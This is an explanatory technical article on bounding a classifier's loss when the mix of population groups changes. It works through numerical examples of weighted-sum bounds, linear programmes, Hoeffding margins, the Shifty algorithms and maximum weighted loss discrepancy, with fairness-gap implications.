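# Bounding a Classifier's Loss When the Mix of Groups in the Population Changes

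## Groups, losses and a changed population mix

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example by marking patients as high risk or not. Before relying on one, users usually test it on cases whose right answers they know and count the mistakes. The error rate describes the population that supplied those cases, but the classifier may then be used in a population with a different mix of groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a healthcare risk model trained on data from academic medical centres. A minority group makes up 10% of those data but 30% of the population in the region where the model will be used. If the model does worse on that group, its error rate in the region will be higher than the one measured at the centres, although neither the model nor the patients in either group have changed.

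If only the proportions of the groups change, developers can use data from the centres alone to calculate an upper limit, or bound, on that rise before anyone uses the model in the region. Deriving the bound requires a few definitions and one assumption.

### Average loss as a weighted sum

A loss is a number from 0 to 1 that records how badly the classifier did on one case. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Its average over a population is the probability of a mistake, or error rate (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Other losses also take account of how confident the classifier was. One of these, the log loss, is common in training but has no upper limit, because a classifier that gives the right answer a probability near zero can incur an arbitrarily large loss. Results about finite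 samples usually rely on an upper limit, so anyone working with the log loss has to cap it and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The source population is the one that supplied the test data, and the deployment population is the one in which people then use the classifier. Many papers call these the "training" and "test" distributions, which can be confusing because a developer's test set normally comes from the source population.

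A group is any subset of cases that a rule picks out, such as an age band or the women within it. In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019) represent a group as a function that returns 1 for cases inside it and 0 for cases outside. The function may depend on the true label as well as the inputs, so "applicants under 30 who would have repaid" is a valid group even though a lender can't identify its members in advance. A group's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and its loss is the average loss over its members.

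When the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, the average loss of the population is the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by the group's share:

average loss = (share of group 1 × loss of group 1) + (share of group 2 × loss of group 2) + …

This is bookkeeping. Adding up everyone's loss in one go or group by group gives the same total.

Take a source population with two groups and some invented numbers. Group A has a share of 0.8 and a loss of 0.10. Group B has a share of 0.2 and a loss of 0.30. The average loss is

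0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14.

Now let B's share double to 0.4 in the deployment population, while the classifier does exactly as well as before on each group. The average becomes

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18.

In 1,000 cases from the source population, the classifier makes 80 mistakes on group A and 60 on group B. In 1,000 cases from the deployment population, it makes 60 on A and 120 on B.

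*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows that with two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in one group's share times the gap between its loss and the other's. Here (0.4 − 0.2) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.04, which is the same answer in fewer steps. The average changes only if both factors are nonzero, and it rises only if the mix shifts toward groups with higher loss. If B's share had fallen to 0.1, the average would have dropped to 0.12.

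It helps to compare each group's loss with the population average rather than with other groups' losses. The group discrepancy is the group's loss minus the average loss in the source population, which is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 for B and 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 for A. Weighted by the groups' shares, the discrepancies always sum to zero (here, 0.2 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0). A small group's loss can therefore be far above the average while everyone else's is only slightly below it, so a good overall score is weak evidence about rare groups. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, in which two majority groups together supplied 90% of the training data. The model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was only about 31% on the worst group.

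### How a change of shares differs from other shifts

Here x stands for the inputs the classifier sees and y for the true label. Researchers use "dataset shift" for any difference between the source and deployment populations in how x and y occur together, and they distinguish several kinds.

In covariate shift, inputs (also called covariates) become more or less common, but the link from inputs to labels stays the same. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, uses the example of predicting lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given set of habits, so the right prediction for someone with those habits stays the same. The average loss can still change, because the ban changes how common the habits are for which the classifier tends to make errors.

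Under label shift, by contrast, the classes become more or less common while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes prevention efforts that make an infection rarer without changing the clinical signs in people who have it. Label shift can also be deliberate. Storkey notes that developers often discard data from common classes to balance a dataset, which makes rare events far more frequent in their data than in the world.

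Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, if manufacturers altered cigarettes so that the same smoking habits carried a different risk, predictions that used to be right would be wrong, and counting smokers would not reveal this.

Dataset shift can also come from a change in each group's share of the population. Storkey gives the example of a product made in several factories, where the proportion from each depends on the retailer's supply chain. Each factory's output has its own characteristics, which he presumes stay the same while the proportions change. He suggests that this may be the most common form of dataset shift.

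A change in the groups' shares is a special case of covariate shift if the rule that defines the groups uses only inputs, such as age. If the groups are the classes, the change is label shift. *Mind the GAP* (2024) treats the change as label shift for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the "blond" class makes up 15% of the training examples and a larger part of the test set.

The awkward case is a rule that uses something the classifier never sees. Suppose that parts from two factories are equally likely to have certain measurements, and that among parts with those measurements, 2% from the first factory fail and 6% from the second. When each factory supplies half the stock, 4% of the parts with those measurements fail. When the second factory supplies three quarters of the stock, 5% fail (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6%). An analyst who has only measurements and failures will conclude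 that the link between them has changed and call this concept shift, while one who also knows which factory made each part will find that each factory's failure rate is stable and only the mix has changed.

The names of these shifts don't reliably show which change an author means. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other on whether the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. "Subpopulation shift" is also used inconsistently. Asiaee and Aryan, Kim and colleagues, *Mind the GAP* and *ProME* (2026) all use it for a change in the groups' shares of the population, whereas *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes it in words as a change in the data within a subgroup, which is close to the opposite. The equation that specifies what stays fixed is a safer guide when judging a bound.

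### The fixed-groups assumption

Bounds on a changed mix apply that equation to the groups. In Asiaee and Aryan's formal version, inputs and labels have the same joint distribution within each group in the source and deployment populations, and only the groups' shares may differ. A member of group B drawn at random at deployment is then statistically the same as one drawn at random from the test data.

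This assumption is stronger than the calculation requires. The weighted sum is correct as long as each group's average loss for the classifier in question stays the same when the mix changes. But the stronger assumption covers every classifier, so developers can retrain or replace the model without checking again whether the group losses stay the same.

Covariate shift alone does not guarantee that the loss within each group stays the same. If the groups are age bands and a smoking ban leads people in every band to smoke less, the loss within each band may change even though the link from habits to cancer and the share of each band do not. A group's loss also can't be measured if the source data contain no examples from that group. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs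 at night. If the source data contain no night images, the night group has a share of zero there and no measured loss to carry over.

Whether the assumption holds depends a good deal on how one defines the groups. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) describes a sampling process that discards some of the positive cases from a disadvantaged group. Suppose the group has 100 positive and 100 negative cases at deployment, the sampling discards half of the positives, and the classifier errs on 40% of positives and 10% of negatives. The group's loss is then (20 + 10) / 150 = 0.20 in the sampled data and (40 + 10) / 200 = 0.25 at deployment. Grouping by the sensitive attribute alone therefore shows a change in the group's loss, even though only the shares of positives and negatives have changed. Splitting the group by label as well gives losses of 0.40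 and 0.10 in both populations. The paper therefore advises that the label is a good attribute to group by for this kind of bias.

The simplest change of shares raises one group's share and shrinks everything outside the group in proportion, which Khani and colleagues call tilting the population toward the group. The assumption then requires the distribution to stay fixed outside the group as well as inside it. Suppose people over 65 have a share of 0.2, and people under 30 and people in between have 0.4 each. A tilt that raises the over-65s to 0.4 lowers the other two bands to 0.3 each. If the middle band instead stays at 0.4 and the under-30s fall to 0.2, the change is not a tilt toward the over-65s, even if the distribution within each band stays the same, because the mix outside the group has changed.

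Tilt in this sense differs from exponential tilting, a standard statistical operation that multiplies each case's probability by an exponential function of some feature and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. (Storkey's "factor component shift", in which the strengths of exponential factors vary, has this form.) If the feature is age in years, an 80-year-old gains more weight than a 70-year-old, so the distribution within the over-65 band changes too. The two operations agree when the feature is group membership, because every member then gets the same factor.

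### What a bound adds to a test score

The test score of 0.14 in the two-group example applies to one mix of the groups. Developers who know the new shares, perhaps from a census, do not need a bound because they can put the shares into the weighted sum and calculate the loss. Asiaee and Aryan work in that setting. Often, though, nobody knows the shares before the system runs, or the shares will keep changing, as in Storkey's example of a university network whose traffic varies over the year as different groups of students come and go. Developers also do not yet have labelled cases from the deployment population for a second test.

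A bound covers a whole range of mixes. If B's share is at most 0.4, the average loss is at most 0.18, because the loss rises as B's share grows. Before the first real case arrives, a hospital or a bank can compare 0.18 with the highest loss it will accept. The bound may be pessimistic. If B's share turns out to be 0.25, for example, the loss is only 0.15.

According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the wider aim of such work is to bound the error in a new population using the error in the old one and a measure of the shift between them. For a changed mix of groups, Khani and colleagues bound the loss by the source loss plus the largest weighted discrepancy of any group, so nobody has to guess which group will grow.

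The calculations above treat 0.10 and 0.30 as true losses, meaning averages over entire populations. Developers can only estimate these from a test sample, which contains fewer cases from the rarer group. If 200 of 1,000 test cases belong to B, the measured loss for B has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 0.03, so a measurement of 0.24 would not be unusual. With that measurement, a loss of 0.10 for A and a share of 0.4 for B, the weighted sum gives a supposed upper bound of 0.156, which is below the true loss of 0.18 at that mix.

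Given the fixed-groups assumption, a bound on true losses follows from algebra and always holds, but it can fail when sample estimates replace the true losses. Adding a margin for sampling error gives a bound that holds with a stated probability, for instance for 95% of the test samples that developers might have drawn. Khani and colleagues first prove the inequality for true losses, then separately ask how many cases are needed to bring the estimated discrepancy within a chosen distance of the true one. The margin covers only sampling error, so it does not protect against a change in a group's loss. If B's loss at deployment were 0.40 instead of 0.30, the average at the new shares would be 0.22, and a larger test set from the source population would not have revealed the change.

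## Bounding the loss when the groups and the range of new shares are known

Developers can often name the groups that matter and estimate a range for each group's future share of the population. A hospital might expect from regional records that people over 65 will make up between 10% and 30% of its patients. To calculate a bound from these ranges, the developers first measure each group's loss on held-out data, meaning labelled cases not used in training. They then add a margin to each measurement to get an upper confidence limit, which the group's true loss will exceed only with a small, stated probability. Finally, they find the mix of groups within the ranges that gives the highest sum of these limits, weighted by each group's share, and use that sum as the bound.

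The last step is easier to follow if we treat the measured losses as exact for now. Take three groups that do not overlap and together cover everyone, with invented numbers:

| Group | Source share | Loss | Permitted new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The average loss in the source population is 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.128.

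### Finding the worst permitted mix

Finding the worst mix is a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns that obey linear limits. The unknowns here are the three new shares, which must stay within their ranges and sum to 1. Standard software solves such problems almost instantly, even for hundreds of groups.

With only a minimum and a maximum for each share, there is also a solution by hand. Start every group at its minimum, which uses up 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55 of the population. Then give the remaining 0.45 to the group with the highest loss until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, and so on. C takes 0.20, B takes 0.20 and A takes the last 0.05. The worst mix is therefore 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and its loss is

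0.35 × 0.08 + 0.35 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.028 + 0.049 + 0.090 = 0.167.

In any other permitted mix, some group is below its maximum share while a group with a lower loss is above its minimum. Moving a little of the population from the lower-loss group to the higher-loss group would raise the average loss, so that mix can't be the worst.

Developers can add what else they know about the new population as extra limits on the shares. If they are sure that B and C together will make up no more than half of the population, the worst mix becomes 0.50 A, 0.20 B and 0.30 C, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.158. The calculation does not use the source shares, which matter only because they usually determine how many test cases come from each group.

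### How the change in loss depends on the change in shares

Subtracting the old weighted sum from the new one gives a formula for the change in average loss:

change in loss = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × group loss.

For the worst mix above, this is −0.25 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.039, the difference between 0.167 and 0.128. The changes in share always sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every group's loss does not change the result. Developers can therefore use group discrepancies in place of losses.

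A cruder bound needs only two numbers. The first is the total variation distance between the old and new shares, which measures how much of the population moves between groups. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, because increases in some groups' shares are matched by decreases in others'. Here it is (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.25. The second is the range of the group losses, 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

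These two are enough because the change in loss equals the share that moves times the difference in average loss between the groups that grow and those that shrink. The shares of B and C rise by 0.25 in total, with an average loss of (0.10 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.30) / 0.25 = 0.236. A's share falls by 0.25, with a loss of 0.08. The change is therefore 0.25 × (0.236 − 0.08) = 0.039, as before. Both averages must lie between the lowest and highest group losses, so the change is at most the total variation distance times the range, or 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.055, which gives a bound of 0.183.

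Kim and colleagues prove this inequality for any number of groups, and for falls in the loss as well as rises. They turn it into an equation by multiplying the right-hand side by an "alignment factor" between −1 and 1. The factor is positive when the population moves toward groups with higher loss and negative when it moves toward groups with lower loss. In the example it is 0.156 / 0.22, or about 0.71, because some of the growth goes to B, whose loss is not the highest. With two groups whose losses differ, any change of shares makes the factor exactly 1 or −1, so the bound without the factor is exact when the higher-loss group grows.

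The cruder total variation bound is also exact when the developers have no ranges for individual groups and believe only that at most a quarter of the population will move between groups. In the worst case, 0.25 of the population moves from A to C. The shares become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, and the loss is 0.028 + 0.035 + 0.120 = 0.183. No smaller bound is possible when only the total variation distance is known, provided the lowest-loss group's original share is at least as large as that distance. The ranges in the table give a smaller bound because they cap C at 0.30, which rules out this mix.

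*RSD-Poker* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to choose strategies for games with hidden information. Under the fixed-groups assumption, it allows any deployment mix within a chosen distance of the shares in the calibration data, measured as the sum of absolute changes (twice the total variation distance). For each way of assigning candidate strategies to groups, one linear programme calculates the worst-case risk as the highest share-weighted sum of upper limits on risk, and another calculates the worst-case utility as the lowest share-weighted sum of lower limits on utility. The method then selects the assignment with the highest worst-case utility among those whose worst-case risk is below a ceiling. Developers can also set ceilings for individual groups, and they can use a fallback strategy with a known risk bound of zero for any group where no candidate qualifies.

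### Bounds from an overall score alone

Sometimes developers know the old and new shares but have only one overall test score, perhaps because a vendor did not publish results by group. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) show how to calculate a bound for this case in *Integral Probability Boundaries*. The problem is again a linear programme, but the unknowns are now the group losses, which can each be anything from 0 to 1 as long as together they are consistent with the overall score.

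This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the goods worth most per unit of weight. Here the capacity is the overall loss, which goes first to the group whose share grows by the largest factor, until that group's loss reaches 1, and then to the group with the next largest factor.

In the three-group example, C's share doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, B's grows by a factor of 1.4, and A's shrinks. If C accounted for the whole overall loss of 0.128, its own loss would be 0.128 / 0.15 = 0.853, which is possible because it is below 1. The loss at the new shares would then be 0.30 × 0.853 = 0.256. If nothing is known about the group losses, they could differ by as much as 1, so the total variation bound is 0.128 + 0.25 = 0.378. The knapsack method lowers this bound by 0.122, and measuring the group losses would lower it by a further 0.089, to 0.167.

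The knapsack bound is most useful for classifiers that rarely make mistakes. If the overall loss were 0.01, the knapsack bound at these shares would be 0.02 and the total variation bound would be 0.26. The advantage is smaller when the loss is near the middle of the scale. In Kulynych and Asoodeh's example, the shares move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall score is 0.5. The total variation bounds put the new score between 0.2 and 0.8, and theirs put it between 0.29 and 0.71.

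### Adding the margin for sampling error

We can now drop the assumption that the measured losses are exact. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, provides an upper confidence limit for each group. If the test set contains n independent cases from a group, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ measured loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The inequality requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1 but makes no other assumption about how losses vary.

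The bound needs all three limits to hold at once. If each one fails with a probability of at most 0.05/3, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.05, so the developers set δ to 0.05/3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.09. Suppose that there are 5,000 test cases, divided among the groups according to their source shares, and that the measured losses happen to equal the true ones:

| Group | Test cases | Measured loss | Margin | Upper limit | Worst new share |
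|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.35 |
| B | 1,250 | 0.14 | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.35 |
| C | 750 | 0.30 | 0.052 | 0.352 | 0.30 |

The weighted sum of the upper limits gives a bound of about 0.206. The change of mix and sampling error each add about 0.039 to the source loss of 0.128.

The developers should run the linear programme on the upper limits rather than on the measured losses. A group with few test cases can have the highest upper limit even if its measured loss is modest, and the worst mix then contains as much of that group as its range permits. In this example, the groups rank in the same order by upper limit as by measured loss.

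Small groups loosen the bound because a group's margin shrinks only with the square root of its number of test cases. If the test set had 75 cases from C instead of 750, C's margin would have been 0.165 and the bound would have risen to about 0.240. Dividing the population into many groups has a similar effect. With 5,000 cases spread evenly over 20 groups, each group has 250 cases and a margin of about 0.11, so the bound is about 0.11 above the largest weighted sum of measured losses, whatever the new shares are.

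Collecting more cases from rare groups helps when those groups have very few. But in the original example, taking about 1,667 cases from each group instead of sampling in proportion to the source shares would lower the bound only from 0.206 to 0.202, because the margin for A would grow as the margin for C shrank.

Asiaee and Aryan find a similar effect in training. With two groups, their limit on the error due to finite data grows with the sum, over groups, of the squared weight divided by the number of cases. Suppose the academic medical centres in their example supply 1,000 cases, 100 of them from the minority group. The sum is 0.1²/100 + 0.9²/900 = 0.00100 at the centres' own mix and 0.3²/100 + 0.7²/900 = 0.00144 at the new region's mix. By this measure, moving to the new mix reduces precision as much as cutting the sample from 1,000 cases to about 690. They therefore recommend training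 with weights between the old and new shares. A bound cannot use these intermediate weights, because it must use the shares that the population might really have.

The same sum leads to a smaller margin for the bound. The three separate limits allow for the possibility that every group's measurement is too low by its full margin at the same time, which is unlikely because the errors are independent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the whole weighted average, avoids this:

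margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2 × sum over groups of (new share)² / n).

With δ = 0.05 and the worst mix from the table, the sum is 0.00026 and the margin is 0.020, which gives a bound of 0.187 instead of 0.206. To cover a range of mixes, the developers calculate the measured average plus the margin for each permitted mix and take the largest result. (They need to check only the corners of the permitted region, where the maximum always lies.)

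They don't have to divide the 5% among the mixes either, because the population will have only one mix. As long as that mix does not depend on the test sample, the limit calculated for it holds with 95% probability. The largest limit over all permitted mixes is at least as high, so it holds with at least that probability.

Separate limits still have a practical advantage. Once they all hold, they hold for every mix, so developers can publish one set of limits and let each hospital or bank apply its own range of shares. When the loss is zero-one, limits based on the binomial distribution can also replace Hoeffding's. These limits use the fact that errors vary less when they are rare, and they lower the bound with separate limits to about 0.19.

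### Shifty algorithms

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, build a confidence test of this sort into training. Their "Shifty" algorithms are for users who want a classifier to satisfy a fairness constraint after the groups' shares change but have no data from the deployment population. The constraint might be that the rates at which a lender approves men and women differ by at most five percentage points.

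A Shifty algorithm trains a candidate classifier on one part of the available data and reserves the rest to test whether the constraint will hold. When the user supplies exact new shares, the test weights each reserved case by its group's new share divided by its old share, so that the old data represent the new mix. The algorithm then calculates an upper confidence limit on how far the candidate violates the constraint. When the user supplies a range for each share, the algorithm searches the permitted mixes for the one with the highest upper limit.

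If that limit is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The candidate may still be fair, because the limit may be high only for lack of data. The same can happen with a ceiling on loss. If a hospital will accept a loss of at most 0.20, the classifier in the three-group example fails with the separate limits (0.206) but passes with the single margin (0.187), although its true worst-case loss is 0.167.

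The guarantee depends on keeping the test data separate. If a developer keeps adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same reserved cases, a version may eventually pass by luck, and the stated probability no longer applies.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on data linking university entrance exams to students' later success. The classifiers it returned satisfied the fairness constraints after the mix of groups changed, while classifiers from existing methods violated them. According to Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a reproduction study that used the original code with small adjustments, the original paper claims that the guarantees involve no loss of performance given enough training data. That condition is harder to meet for rare groups, because wide confidence limits make "No Solution Found"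 more likely.

### Why a fairness gap needs a different bound

A fairness gap compares groups with each other, so it can stay the same while the average loss rises. In the three-group example, the difference between the losses of C and A is 0.22 at both the old and the new shares, but the average loss rises from 0.128 to 0.167. More generally, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a gap does not depend on the sizes of the groups, it can't change for a given classifier unless the distribution inside at least one group changes.

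A change in shares can still alter a gap if the groups that grow are not the ones being compared. Suppose a lender approves 40% of men at every age, 40% of women under 40 and 20% of older women. If half the women who apply are over 40, the approval rate for women is 30% and the gap is 10 percentage points. If older women come to make up 80% of female applicants, the rate falls to 24% and the gap grows to 16 points. Nothing has changed within each combination of age and sex, but the distribution among women as a whole has. A Shifty test with ranges for the shares of the age bands could cover this case.

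Chen and colleagues bound the gap directly from limits on how much the makeup of each compared group changes. Most of their worked results concern demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires a classifier to give the positive decision to the same fraction of each group. Their bound for label shift uses the same arithmetic as the change-in-loss formula, with qualified and unqualified people as the two subgroups. If a classifier accepts 80% of the qualified members of a group and 10% of the unqualified ones, then raising the qualified fraction from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the group's acceptance rate by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07. With two groups, the gap can increase by at most the sum of the changes in their acceptance rates.

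An accurate classifier is more susceptible to this effect than a poor one, because its acceptance rate follows the qualified fraction more closely. The bound is also pessimistic when both groups' acceptance rates move in the same direction, since the changes partly cancel. Label shift does not affect gaps in acceptance among the qualified alone, or among the unqualified alone.

For covariate shift, the bound depends on how unevenly the inputs within each group become more or less common. Chen and colleagues measure this by taking the ratio of each input's new frequency in the group to its old one and calculating the variance of this ratio over the source population. If a group's acceptance rate is β, the rate can change by at most √(β(1 − β) × variance), and the gap between two groups can increase by at most the sum of their limits. Suppose the acceptance rates are 0.5 and 0.2 and the variance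 is 0.04 in both groups. The limits are √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10 and √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08, so the gap of 0.30 can grow to at most 0.48.

Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they measured the gap between women and men. Neither kind of shift described the data exactly, but differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and changes within a state over time looked more like label shift. For changes over time, the label-shift bound was higher than the real change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. For moves between states, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some of the decision thresholds they tried.

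## Bounding the loss from the largest weighted group discrepancy

To find the worst mix with a linear programme, developers must list groups that do not overlap and give a range for each group's new share of the population. Khani and colleagues derive a bound for developers who do not know which group will grow. The bound covers many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women, people over 65 and women over 65.

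The calculation starts from a weighting function w, which gives each group a number from 0 to 1. The largest weighted discrepancy, or MWLD (Khani and colleagues' abbreviation for "maximum weighted loss discrepancy"), is

MWLD = maximum over groups of w × |group loss − average loss|.

A group with a weight of 0 has no effect on MWLD. In the first example, group A has a share of 0.8 and a loss of 0.10, group B has a share of 0.2 and a loss of 0.30, and the average loss is 0.14. If A's weight is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, the weighted discrepancies are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.080, so MWLD is the larger of the two, 0.080.

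In the shift bound, a group's weight w is the new share that developers want to guard against. The tilted population is the source population shifted toward the group until the group's share is w. Khani and colleagues prove that if w is at least the group's present share, the average loss in the tilted population is at most the source loss plus MWLD. In the example, the bound is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. Raising A's share to 0.9 gives a loss of 0.12, and raising B's share to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.20, both within the bound.

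### Proof of the bound

Let π be the group's present share. The average loss in the tilted population is

new loss = w × group loss + (1 − w) × loss outside the group.

The source average is the same sum with π in place of w, so it lies between the group's loss and the loss outside the group. The proof treats groups with below-average and above-average losses separately.

If the group's average loss is at or below the overall average, the average loss outside the group is at or above it. Raising the group's share from π to w then shifts weight to cases whose average loss is the same or lower, so the new loss is no higher than the source loss. MWLD is never negative, so the bound holds.

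If the group's loss is above the average, the definition of MWLD limits how far above it can be, because w × (group loss − average loss) is at most MWLD. The loss outside the group is at most the average. Putting both limits into the sum gives

new loss ≤ (w × average loss + MWLD) + (1 − w) × average loss = average loss + MWLD.

Only the argument for below-average groups uses the condition that w is at least π. Without this condition, the bound can fail. For example, if A and B both have a weight of 0, MWLD is 0, but a tilt that leaves only group B raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.30.

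### How far the bound overstates the rise

For a group with above-average loss, the proof replaces the loss outside the group with the population average, which is higher. An exact formula avoids this step. Let d be the group discrepancy. Discrepancies weighted by share sum to zero, so the loss outside the group is below the average by πd / (1 − π). The change in average loss is therefore

w × d − (1 − w) × πd / (1 − π) = (w − π) / (1 − π) × d.

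If B's share doubles to 0.4, this gives 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.04, which matches the two-group formula of Kim and colleagues.

The bound allows for a rise of w × d from this group, so it overstates the group's actual rise by a factor of w(1 − π) / (w − π). Khani and colleagues pay particular attention to the weight w = √π, which connects MWLD to the variance of individual losses. With this weight, the factor simplifies to (1 − π) / (1 − √π) = 1 + √π, which is close to 1 for rare groups and never exceeds 2.

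For groups A and B, the square-root weight lets B's share grow to √0.2 = 0.447, where the loss is 0.553 × 0.10 + 0.447 × 0.30 = 0.189. B has the larger weighted discrepancy, 0.447 × 0.16 = 0.072, so the bound is 0.212. The bound allows a rise of 0.072, which is 1.447 times the actual rise of 0.049, as the formula predicts.

Because of this slack, the bound still holds when the group's share is somewhat above w. Setting the exact rise equal to w × d shows that it holds up to a share of w + (1 − w)π, which for B is 0.447 + 0.553 × 0.2 = 0.558. If B's share were 0.6, the average loss would be 0.22, which is above the bound.

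Developers can also remove the slack in the bound. To guard against a new share s, they can give the group a weight of (s − π) / (1 − π) instead of s and take the maximum only over groups with above-average loss. The maximum then equals the largest rise in loss that any of the chosen tilts can cause. For B with s = 0.447, the weight is 0.309 and the weighted discrepancy is 0.049.

However, leaving out groups with below-average loss can make the bound too low. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on a group with a share of 0.1 and errs on 20% of everyone else, so the average loss is 0.18. With square-root weights, the small group's weighted discrepancy is √0.1 × 0.18 = 0.057 and everyone else's is √0.9 × 0.02 = 0.019. MWLD therefore gives a bound of 0.237, while a maximum over above-average groups alone gives 0.199. If the small group disappears, the loss rises to 0.20, which only the higher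 bound covers. Developers who use only above-average groups should give "everyone outside the group" a separate weight, high enough to cover any shrinkage they expect in the group.

### Weights that depend on a group's size

Choosing a weight for each group by hand is impractical when there are many groups. Khani and colleagues therefore study weights of the form w = π^k, where 0 < k ≤ 1, so that the new share depends only on the old one. The table shows what different values of k allow for a group with a present share of 1% and for group B. The last column gives the MWLD calculated from groups A and B only. The row for k = 0 is the limit of the family, where any one group may grow to make up the whole population.

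| k | New share of a 1% group | New share of B | Loss at B's new share | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.172 |
| 3/4 | 0.032 | 0.299 | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.189 | 0.212 |
| 1/4 | 0.316 | 0.669 | 0.234 | 0.247 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the paper's definition of the tilted population, π^k is a group's new share, so with k = 1/2 a 1% group may grow to 10% of the population. The multiplier is the new share divided by the old one, or π^(k−1). At this k, it is 10 for a 1% group, about 2.2 for a 20% group and about 1.4 for a 50% group. Smaller groups may therefore grow by larger factors, although their new shares are smaller. The paper describes π^k as the "maximum factor" by which a group's weight increases, and the poster by Khani and colleagues calls it an "up-weighting factor". These terms are easy to misread, because multiplying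 a 1% group's share by π^k would shrink it to 0.1%.

At k = 1 the new share equals the old share, so the tilted population is the source population and the proposition covers no shift. The bound still exceeds the source loss, so it also holds for some growth in a group's share. The exact formula limits the new share to w + (1 − w)π, which becomes π(2 − π) when w = π, so a rare group's share can almost double. B's share can grow from 0.20 to 0.36, where the average loss is 0.64 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.172, the same as the bound in the table.

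The slack also depends on k. For weights of this form, the bound overstates a group's rise at its new share by a factor of (1 − π) / (1 − π^(1−k)), which lies between 1 and 1 / (1 − k). The upper limit is 2 at k = 1/2 and 4 at k = 3/4, and there is no upper limit at k = 1.

For a given MWLD, a smaller k also gives more information about the losses of rare groups. By the definition of MWLD, no group's loss can differ from the average by more than MWLD / w. If MWLD is 0.1 and k = 1, a group with a 25% share must have a loss within 0.4 of the average, but a group with a share of 10% or less could have any loss. With the same MWLD and k = 1/2, the limit for the 25% group falls to 0.2, and only groups with a share of 1% or less could have any loss. But a given classifier has a higher MWLD when k is smaller, because every weight is higher, so lowering k doesn't tighten the limit for every group.

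Khani and colleagues show the trade-off on COMPAS_5, a dataset of 7,214 criminal offenders in which the task is to predict who will reoffend. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, and compared the largest discrepancy among all groups of each size with MWLD / w for several values of k. Small values of k gave tighter limits for small groups, and large values gave tighter limits for large groups.

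A low k makes MWLD harder to estimate, though it might look like the cautious choice for a developer who fears that a rare group could become common. For k = 0, Khani and colleagues prove that no method can estimate MWLD reliably when any group may count.

### Fairness definitions as choices of weight

MWLD also puts several definitions of fairness in one framework. The definitions differ in which groups get a positive weight and how that weight depends on the group's size. The fairness interpretation needs no condition on w, but the shift bound applies only to tilts for which w is at least the present share.

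Group fairness protects a short list of named groups, such as races or sexes. In MWLD, this means giving each named group a weight of 1 and every other group a weight of 0. Khani and colleagues classify equal opportunity as group fairness, with false positives as the loss. When MWLD is used to bound loss under a population shift, a weight of 1 allows any named group to become the whole population. For A and B, the bound is 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30, which is B's loss. The bound is therefore exact if B becomes the whole population, but pessimistic if B remains a minority.

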